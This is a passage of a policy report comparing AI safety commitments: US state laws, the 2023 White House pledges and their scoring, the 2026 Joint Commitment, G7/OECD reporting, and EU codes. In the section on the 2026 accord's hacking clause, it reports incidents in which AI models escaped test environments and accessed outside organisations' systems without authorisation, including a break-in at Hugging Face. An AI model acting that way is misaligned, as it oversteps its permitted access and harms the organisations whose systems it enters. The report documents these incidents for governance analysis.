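One reasonable defence of keeping two documents is that a company that risked a fine for missing any goal it published would probably publish fewer and easier ones. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as a critic of prescriptive rules, argues that the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the best standards, and sees SB 53's flexibility as a possible strength. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards but objects that the companies now write them instead. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, but would learn little about whether its models were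 safe.

Under both laws, a developer still largely chooses its thresholds and tests and judges its own results. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and follows it. According to Gallagher, neither law requires an independent body to verify compliance.

The laws may not last in their present form. On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. The recommendation does not itself change state law, but if Congress adopted it, frameworks could become purely voluntary again in the United States.

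Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants legislation that goes further than the state laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. Amodei describes the company's steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time.

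## Company pledges to the White House

The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 involved only one government, but they became a model for later international pledges. The Seoul signatories, for example, reaffirmed several of them. The White House promises are also the best-measured voluntary commitments in the field, because Wang and colleagues checked every signatory against every promise. In September 2026, six companies made a shorter set of promises to a different president, and in December they agreed on dates for carrying them out.

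### Eight commitments, three rounds

According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the president and vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. Those four signed the voluntary commitments in July, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching its AI features.

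The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. Test models with internal and external red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses.
2. Share information about dangers with other companies and governments, and join a forum for developing common standards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
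5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks.
6. Publish a report on the abilities, limits and risks of each significant new model.
7. Carry out research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the pledges are quite detailed. Red teams must give significant attention to whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find security flaws in software, control physical equipment or copy itself. Others are little more than statements of goodwill. Under the seventh pledge, companies "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, with no indication of how much would be enough.

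The White House also changed which models the pledge covered. In July, the pledge applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. From September, it applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. This change brought in companies some way behind the leaders, whose next model might not have qualified under the July wording, but neither version covered models already in use.

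The text sets no deadlines or penalties and does not assign anyone to monitor compliance. Only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish evidence as they go along.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, giving 480 scores. A company earned one point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analyses, and considered only evidence they had gathered by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model on that date.

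The research team started with documents such as technical reports, safety policies and blog posts, then used an AI search service to find others it had missed. Two researchers scored all 480 pairs independently and agreed on 363, about three-quarters. The whole team discussed the remaining 117 until it reached agreement. Ambiguous wording in the pledge was a major cause of the disagreements, which suggests that a company and its critics could also read the same promise differently in good faith.

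### One commitment worked through

The third commitment, for example, covers model weights, which a thief could copy to run the model without the developer's safeguards. It was scored on three indicators, one for each thing the text says companies must do to protect unreleased weights: limit access to staff who need it for their jobs, run a robust programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment.

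Anthropic earned two of the three points. It had described security measures to protect weights, and its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme. Anthropic missed the third point because the policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to weights. OpenAI and Microsoft also earned two each, for secure research environments and access controls. Amazon and Google earned one each.

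The other 11 companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The 16 signatories therefore earned eight of a possible 48 points, or 17 per cent. The study gives 22.9 per cent in one place, which would be the result if Palantir had met all three indicators. Weight security ranks last among the pledges with either figure, but the lower one is probably right, because the study lists Palantir among the companies with zero and notes that no company earned full marks.

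A zero on this commitment is hard to interpret because the companies promised to protect their model weights but not to describe how, and too much detail could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the promise made little sense for some signatories, which largely do not develop models. But the companies that scored points disclosed something about their security, which suggests that others could too.

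The commitment also allows companies to publish a model's weights, provided they protect them until then. In July 2023 the companies promised to release weights "only when intended", but *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that the announcement gave no details of how they should decide when to release them. Meta had already let users download and modify some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies were more cautious.

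### What the companies scored

The average score across all companies and indicators was 53 per cent, but averages for the eight commitments varied widely.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs of AI origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
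| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The high score for watermarks is misleading because only eight of the 16 companies made models that produced sound or images, and the researchers gave the others full marks by default. Anthropic, for example, received four of its 24 points this way. Excluding the watermark commitment would lower the overall average from 53 to about 47 per cent.

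OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. IBM was next with 53 per cent. Apple came last with four points, or 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Every other company had signed at least 15 months before that date.

The six highest-scoring companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. Its members averaged 74 per cent, and the other signatories averaged 41 per cent. Membership helped companies earn points on two of the information-sharing indicators, but those can account for at most seven percentage points of the 33-point gap.

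Wang and colleagues also found that companies in the first round scored higher than those in the second, averaging 69 per cent against 45. They suggest that the commitments better matched the early signatories' business practices. But the two patterns are nearly the same, because the first round consisted of the forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the second-round average. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made the difference.

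All 16 companies earned a point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. All 16 also earned a point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every risk area listed in the pledge. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

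Companies sometimes judged their own compliance more generously than the researchers did. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting, because they expected information sharing to involve information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but had not made clear that the programme covered its AI systems.

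The researchers scored leniently where the pledge was vague. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A high score therefore means that a company took some step towards what it promised, but it may also have acted against that promise.

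### What the scores cannot show

A score of zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A firm that had excellent security but disclosed nothing about it would score the same as one with no security. Scores could also be too high, because the researchers relied on companies' own descriptions and did not inspect their actual practices.

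The overall scores also favour companies that publish a lot, because every indicator counts equally and public reporting has seven, compared with three for weight security. Listing a model's appropriate uses raised a company's score as much as setting up a programme to catch insiders stealing the model. The scores for individual commitments are more useful to readers mainly concerned about theft or weapons.

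An earlier review by MIT Technology Review reached broadly similar results using different evidence. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine asked the seven original signatories in 2024 how they had met each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. It found signs of progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing and reporting. The similarity makes it less likely that the study's pattern comes only from what companies chose to put on their websites, though the replies were also the companies' own accounts.

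Neither review can show how companies would have behaved without the pledge. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed, or similar companies that never signed. Their search also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, at least six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing. The gap between OpenAI and Apple shows that signatories differed greatly in what they disclosed, but not whether signing changed either company.

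At least eight signatories had publicly discussed how they were meeting the commitments. The researchers single out Anthropic for a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its voluntary commitments, including those made at Seoul. The page shows outsiders what the company believes it has done, though the researchers do not treat it as proof that Anthropic kept its promises.

### Outliving the executive order

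The commitments outlived President Biden's executive order on AI partly because they were the companies' own promises, so the next administration had nothing to rescind. The Biden administration, which had obtained the commitments, had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but it left behind no body to do so after its term ended.

The pledge may no longer be in force, because it was meant to last only until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" took effect. The White House text does not specify which country's regulations count, or whether a single state's would be enough. California and New York now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's AI Act covers some of the same issues. A company could argue that these laws have ended its 2023 promises, at least in part.

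### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All of these companies except xAI had also signed in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the six highest scorers in the 2023 set, did not sign.

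The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
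2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

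The accord's four layers resemble the structure that banks and listed companies use to control financial risk. The accord also addresses governance, the area in which SaferAI's researchers found typical safety frameworks furthest behind the best provisions. It covers who monitors the models and who is told about problems, but unlike the Seoul signatories, companies do not promise in any of the layers to stop developing or releasing a model.

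The clause on hacking reflects recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before that break-in. If the report is accurate, the second and fourth layers are the relevant ones. Staff evidently saw a problem, and a board committee that received their reports could have insisted on a fix. Whether it would have depends on its members' independence, which an accord between companies and a president cannot guarantee.

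The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Asked about misuse, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it is the most obvious federal agency to punish a company that falsely claimed to be keeping its pledge. Trump did not rule out such enforcement, but he gave companies little reason to expect it.

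### Dates added in December

The September text gave no dates. On 3 December, the White House published a set of deadlines after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments for each company:

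| Step | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up a team inside the company to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The December list names SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of it.

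Most of these steps are easy to verify if companies announce them, and fixed dates make delays obvious. But the January commitment on board committees is weaker than it looks, because a company could aim to hold a meeting, fail to hold it, and still have kept the commitment. A Chinese account of the deadlines, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), describes a firmer promise to set up the committees by the end of January. It also reports that the "critical areas" the new controls must monitor are not yet fully defined.

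The dates are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they have to adopt minimum standards for their controls. An auditor who starts promptly may have little to audit against. This could be an advantage if the auditor helps make the standards stricter, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging whether the company meets it. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company that hired an auditor on 31 December and received the first report two years later would have met every date on the list.

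### Supporters and critics

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start" and said it would not be the only thing the companies did. Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more reserved, saying that AI has "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still under discussion.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

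Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the approach altogether. Pascal argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from companies' unsafe decisions. On this view, better internal controls don't change companies' main incentive. An auditor can tell a board that a model is dangerous, but the board still answers to shareholders who may lose money if a competitor releases first. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

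A narrower criticism concerns oversight of the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors and sees a giant loophole in the deal. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter requirements, but the question is still a good one. The terms that Mascellino and Duball report require an auditor to be independent, but do not specify the auditor's qualifications, how much access the company must give, or who chooses and pays the auditor, so a company may be able to pick an undemanding one.

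The accord's value also depends on what could have replaced it. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety and Congress is at an impasse, so a federal law was not a realistic alternative in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete. Outside audits are better than no federal action, unless the accord helps opponents block a later law.

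### Precision, dates and checking

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16, in three rounds | 6 |
| Main subject | What companies should do about their models | Who inside and outside the company should oversee this |
| Dates | None | None at first; five steps due by 31 December 2026 or 31 January 2027 |
| Checking | No one named | Internal team, external auditor and board committee |
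| Public reports | One for each significant new model | None among the reported terms |
| Penalty | None | None announced |

The 2023 text is more precise on substance. Its commitment on weights uses the vague word "robust", but it requires a company to restrict access, look for insider threats and store the weights securely. The 2026 text requires controls but leaves most of their content to standards that the companies have yet to write. It is more precise about organisation, though, because the 2023 text let signatories decide who, if anyone, would be responsible.

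The 2026 promises are easier to assess because they have dates. Wang and colleagues could not mark any company as late, because the 2023 text set no deadlines. By February 2027, anyone will be able to ask whether each of the six companies has taken the five steps, which takes far less interpretation to answer than whether a company has advanced privacy.

The 2026 accord provides for stronger checks than the 2023 pledge but less public disclosure. An auditor with good access can find out what Wang and colleagues could not, such as whether an insider threat programme exists and works. But the auditor reports to the company's board, whereas under the 2023 pledge companies promised public reports on their models. Unless the companies or the auditors publish the findings, outsiders will know that an audit took place but not whether the company passed.

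In August 2026, the administration showed companies a draft of a related voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only the companies invited to take part would see the details. Government vetting could be more independent than a review by an auditor paid by the company, but the public cannot judge how strict it is because the criteria are secret.

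## The G7 code of conduct and its company reports

Unlike the White House and Seoul pledges, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers has a standard form on which companies can report how they apply it. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 launched in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The OECD opened the reporting scheme on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and organisations have since filed two rounds of reports. The OECD publishes every report with a date, so anyone can check which companies reported again.

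### Eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions as "voluntary guidance". Many of them resemble the White House commitments, including those on testing, public reporting, model weights and AI-generated content. Under the code, companies should also watch for misuse after release. The code goes further than the White House text in two areas. Companies should publish their risk management policies, and they should safeguard privacy and copyright in training data.

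Most of the code's wording is soft, with many uses of "should" and "are encouraged to". In a few places organisations "commit" to something, although the code has no list of signatories and no procedure for joining. Under a general prohibition, companies should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The code does not define a substantial risk, so the prohibition is harder to apply than the Seoul promise to hold back a model that exceeds a threshold the company has set.

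The G7 intended the code as a stopgap while governments developed "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. It also promised to work on ways to monitor whether companies carried out the code's actions. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the G7's digital working group gave this task to the OECD in 2024, under Italy's presidency.

### How reporting works

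Organisations that develop or use advanced AI can report if they are from an eligible country. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, explains that a country qualifies if it belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. These conditions exclude organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, two Emirati organisations that signed at Seoul, therefore could not have reported. Chinese developers also appear to be ineligible, since China meets none of the three conditions.

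The first questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them, reporting on AI systems, internal governance, labelling AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. Most were open questions with no limit on length. On 28 May 2026 the OECD replaced it with the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which mixes tick boxes and written answers. The new form marks which questions suit model developers, companies that build applications on those models, and organisations that only use AI.

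Version 2.0 also gives companies a place to report on their summit pledges. One question, which refers to the Seoul commitments, is about how a company defines the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable. A question on usage data and a tick box on multilingual testing come from the New Delhi commitments. A company can complete these items without having kept the pledges. If it has no formal thresholds, it can describe its general policies instead, and if it publishes no usage data, it can tick "no".

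The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires each organisation to attest that its report is accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff confirm that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may ask for more information, some of it not for publication, but they do not assess the substance of the answers or check whether they are true.

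The rules require a new report at least every 12 months. The OECD may remove an organisation that misses this deadline from its "HAIP Brand" web page, which displays participants' names and logos. It may also remove one that gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report, but someone outside the OECD would probably have to discover the problem first. Removal would do a company little harm, because the OECD already warns readers that a listing is neither an endorsement nor proof of compliance with the code. The OECD presents even the yearly report as optional in its announcements. When it launched version 2.0, the OECD (2026) said that organisations "are invited to update their reports annually".

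### Who came back

The OECD's list contains 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to 30 November.

| | 2025 | 2026 (to 30 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| From organisations that reported in both years | 16 | 16 |
| From organisations that reported only in that year | 9 | 19 |
| From Seoul signatories | 5 | 5 |
| From organisations in France | 0 | 10 |

Sixteen of the first 25 participants filed again, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and, apparently, Google. The nine that had not were Amazon, SoftBank, AI21, Preferred Networks, ABEJA, KYP.ai, Milestone, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small American research and education business.

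Probably not all nine companies have given up on reporting. Amazon, Milestone and ABEJA filed their first reports in October and November 2025, so none was more than seven weeks late. TELUS Digital's parent company, TELUS, filed again. In May, the OECD (2026) named five of the nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, among the organisations that had pledged to report on the new form. AI21, an Israeli model developer, and West Lake are the clearest cases of participants that stopped.

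However, only about 20 of the roughly 55 organisations that pledged in May to report had done so by the end of November. Mistral AI and the consultancy Capgemini were among those that had not. The pledge had no deadline, so they have not strictly broken it. The OECD only encouraged organisations to report by 1 September if they wanted their answers included in its next analysis.

The OECD could not have applied its 12-month rule strictly without removing some of its best-known participants. Most first-round reports date from April 2025 or earlier, so companies that waited for the new form were already late when it appeared. Eight returning organisations, including OpenAI and Microsoft, have second reports labelled third-quarter 2026, at least 14 months after their first. Old reports also stay online, and readers can tell that AI21's has lapsed only by checking its date.

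Growth in the second round came mostly from outside the group of leading developers. Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, probably because France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers. The number of Seoul signatories stayed at five, because Cohere joined and Amazon did not return.

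Meta, xAI, Apple, Nvidia, IBM and Mistral have not reported in either year, although all are based in eligible countries. Only six of the 20 Seoul signatories have ever filed a report, and at most five of the other 14 were ineligible. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the framework reported in the first round.

### Two answers to one question

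The first question on the 2025 form was how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answers that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before release, and that one with a "Critical" score needs them before further development. The company classifies risks as acceptable, requiring mitigation or unacceptable, and lists eight areas that receive particular attention, including privacy and help with biological attacks.

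Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence referring readers to a section of the company's online Transparency Hub. About 33 of the report's 39 answers do little more than point to other pages. The report is 10 pages long, while OpenAI's is 30 and Microsoft's is 60, according to Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions.

Readers can't tell from these two answers which company treats risk more strictly. Anthropic links to a page that it can change at any time, so its report is a poor record of what the company was telling the public in April 2025, though keeping one page makes some sense when the same material would otherwise be copied into several reports. OpenAI's answer is fuller but not much easier to test, because it mentions "defined risk thresholds" without giving them. The two reports are directly comparable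 on a yes-or-no question about whether the company uses incident reports to help identify risks, and both companies answered yes.

Version 2.0 would make the answers look more alike. Both companies could presumably tick the box for having extra safeguards at dangerous capability thresholds, even if those thresholds were very different. Readers would still need the written answers to make a useful comparison.

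### What analysts found in the reports

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*. The analysis, which covers 20 first-round reports, only summarises what companies wrote about themselves. The OECD's article on the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, notes that larger technology firms tend to evaluate risk with more advanced methods, and that developers of highly capable models have set thresholds for additional safeguards. Larger firms were testing watermarks and similar tools, but few organisations had adopted them. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, adds that companies emphasised the influence of EU legislation on how they govern AI. Some of the conduct they reported under the voluntary code may therefore be due more to law than to the code.

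Bogen and colleagues looked at 24 reports and also sought views from people who had not filed one. They received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, along with developers, AI users and civil society groups. They recruited survey respondents through channels such as LinkedIn and mailing lists, so the answers do not represent the whole AI industry. About half the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

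Their main criticism is that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Thirteen reports covered company-wide practice, ten mixed this with information about particular models, and one focused on models, which made the reports hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues blame the questions for part of this, because many covered whether an organisation did something but not how.

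The Brookings study also noted that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than their resources would allow and relied on documents they had already published. Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which filed reports, and one of the study's contributors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The study's criticism of large developers makes it less likely that these ties softened its findings much.

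For an article on the OECD's website that is also called *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, University of Tokyo researchers asked 11 of the first 19 participants why they took part. Most of the 11 were Japanese firms, and four were American. Some companies wanted to show governments that they were ready for regulation, and others were writing for business customers or potential recruits. Many said that preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because departments had to agree on terms and on who was responsible for what. This is some evidence that reporting changes how companies work, but it comes from the companies themselves, and the researchers did not interview any that had declined to report.

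### Disclosure without ranking

The OECD hopes that companies will disclose more if nobody punishes them for what they reveal. In its 2026 announcement, the OECD argued that comparable information builds trust and accountability and helps good practices spread. The OECD's article on the first round, which does not necessarily represent the organisation's official views, reports broad agreement that the reports should not become a competitive ranking. Participants feared that ranking would penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Several had objected strongly when researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025.

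The point about honesty is sound, because if a company that admits a weakness scores lower than one that leaves it out, the next round of reports will contain fewer admissions. But companies also have an obvious interest in avoiding low scores, and many of the first reports were vague even though no one was ranking them. Bogen and colleagues also see a drawback in not comparing companies, since one with strong practices gains little from reporting if readers cannot distinguish it from a weaker competitor. They suspect that some companies would resist closer comparison because it could expose gaps.

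Outside scoring does not seem to have stopped the largest developers from reporting. In 2025, SaferAI gave mostly low scores to the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and all four companies apparently filed new reports with the OECD the following year. A small firm with less to gain from publicity might react differently. Meta, Nvidia and xAI have not joined the scheme even though it does not rank participants, and they face no penalty for staying out.

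## Leaving or refusing European voluntary codes

The European Union has two voluntary codes for technology companies, an older one on disinformation and a newer one on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. Unlike the Seoul and White House pledges, each code is backed by a law that applies whether or not a company signs, an arrangement known as co-regulation. Twitter, now X, left the disinformation code in 2023, and Meta refused to sign the AI code in 2025.

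### Twitter leaves the disinformation code

The Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as self-regulation. According to the European Commission, the signatories strengthened it in 2022 so that it could later gain recognition under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require these companies to assess "systemic risks", including harm to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable measures against them.

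Twitter had agreed to follow the code before Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022. The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023) reported that in early 2023 Twitter was the only major platform to send the EU an incomplete report, one short of data. Musk's job cuts had also eliminated its entire Brussels office. Twitter had therefore started to fall behind on its commitments months before it formally left.

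Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, announced Twitter's departure from the code of practice on disinformation on 26 May 2023. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote, adding that fighting disinformation would be a legal obligation from 25 August (Agence Europe, *Twitter leaves code of practice on disinformation*, 2023). Vera Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, called the decision irresponsible at a time of Russian disinformation but insisted that the code remained strong (Carbonaro and Khatsenkova, Euronews, 2023). In June, she warned that the Commission would vigorously scrutinise Twitter's compliance with EU law.

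The Commission had designated Twitter a very large platform in April, according to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025). The company left a month after learning that the strictest rules would apply to it and three months before they took effect. It no longer had to meet the code's reporting requirements, but it kept all its duties under the act.

Breton slightly overstated those duties. The DSA requires a platform to examine the risks its service creates and take reasonable steps to address them. It does not ban disinformation, much of which is legal, or specify which false posts a platform must remove. Signatories can cite the code's measures as their reasonable steps, while Twitter would have to defend measures of its own.

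### What X was fined for

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, almost seven months after the company left the code, and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. This was the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches, and leaving the code is not one of them:

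1. X's blue checkmark misled users, because anyone could pay for "verified" status.
2. X's public archive of advertisements was not transparent enough.
3. X did not give researchers proper access to public data.

The Commission based the amount of the fine on the gravity, duration and impact of these infringements, according to Bellissens's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

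The second and third breaches concern subjects that the disinformation code also covers, since signatories can commit to archiving political advertisements and sharing data with researchers. X had withdrawn from those commitments, but the act set its own requirements on both subjects. A signatory that ran its advertising archive the same way would have risked the same fine.

The proceedings also covered X's measures against information manipulation, including Community Notes, a system in which users add context to misleading posts. These measures are much closer to the main purpose of the code. That part of the investigation was still open when the Commission announced the fine, so the decision did not establish what a platform outside the code has to do about disinformation.

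X was the first company to face formal proceedings under the DSA and the first to be fined. It had changed its verification system and restricted researchers' access, which were good reasons to investigate any large platform, though the timing is also consistent with the Commission singling it out for leaving. The Commission also had good reason to open a second investigation in January 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that this investigation concerns Grok, the AI tool built into X, and followed the appearance on the platform of manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material.

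### The code becomes part of the law's machinery

The disinformation code's remaining signatories chose to tie it more closely to the law. *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025) reports that they asked in October 2024 for the code to be converted into a code of conduct under Article 45 of the DSA. They submitted their documents in January 2025. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, endorsed the conversion on 13 February, and it took effect on 1 July.

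ANCOM, the Romanian telecommunications regulator, counted 42 signatories to the converted code, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* described X as the notable exception among the major platforms.

Signing remains voluntary, but it now has two legal effects for the largest platforms. First, each platform must pay an independent auditor to check every year whether it has kept the commitments it accepted. This requirement took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). The DSA already required a yearly audit of these companies' legal duties, so the code's commitments were added to an existing audit.

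Second, the code became a benchmark for compliance with Article 35, the duty to reduce systemic risks. Full adherence may count as an appropriate measure against those risks, according to EUbusiness. This helps companies because Article 35 does not specify what is enough. But under the DSA's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, taking part in a code does not by itself create a presumption of compliance. A signatory gains good evidence of compliance, which the Commission can still find insufficient.

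The conversion also made the consequences of breaking a commitment more serious. Before July 2025, a platform that ignored a commitment mainly risked criticism. Now an auditor can record the failure, and the Commission can consider it when deciding whether the platform has adequately reduced its risks.

Companies could limit this new exposure because each signatory chooses which of the code's commitments to accept for each of its services. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would not keep the fact-checking commitments, which it considered neither appropriate nor effective for its search engine and YouTube. Google remained a signatory, however. Its refusal is harder to notice than X's departure because Google appears on the same list as companies that accepted every relevant commitment.

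Dropping a commitment reduces what an auditor has to check. It may also weaken the company's claim to have addressed its risks, because the Commission refers to *full* adherence as possible evidence of compliance. Google is still bound by Article 35 and would have to rely on other measures, such as how it ranks search results. Its position on this subject is similar to X's, though its overall position is much more comfortable.

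The first platform reports since the conversion appeared in March 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. Platforms must report every six months, while other signatories, such as fact-checkers and research groups, report once a year. The reports contain data on each platform's measures and separate chapters on the war in Ukraine and on elections. Companies write these reports themselves, as they do the G7 reports, but an auditor must now check compliance with the commitments they cover.

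### An easier route through the AI Act

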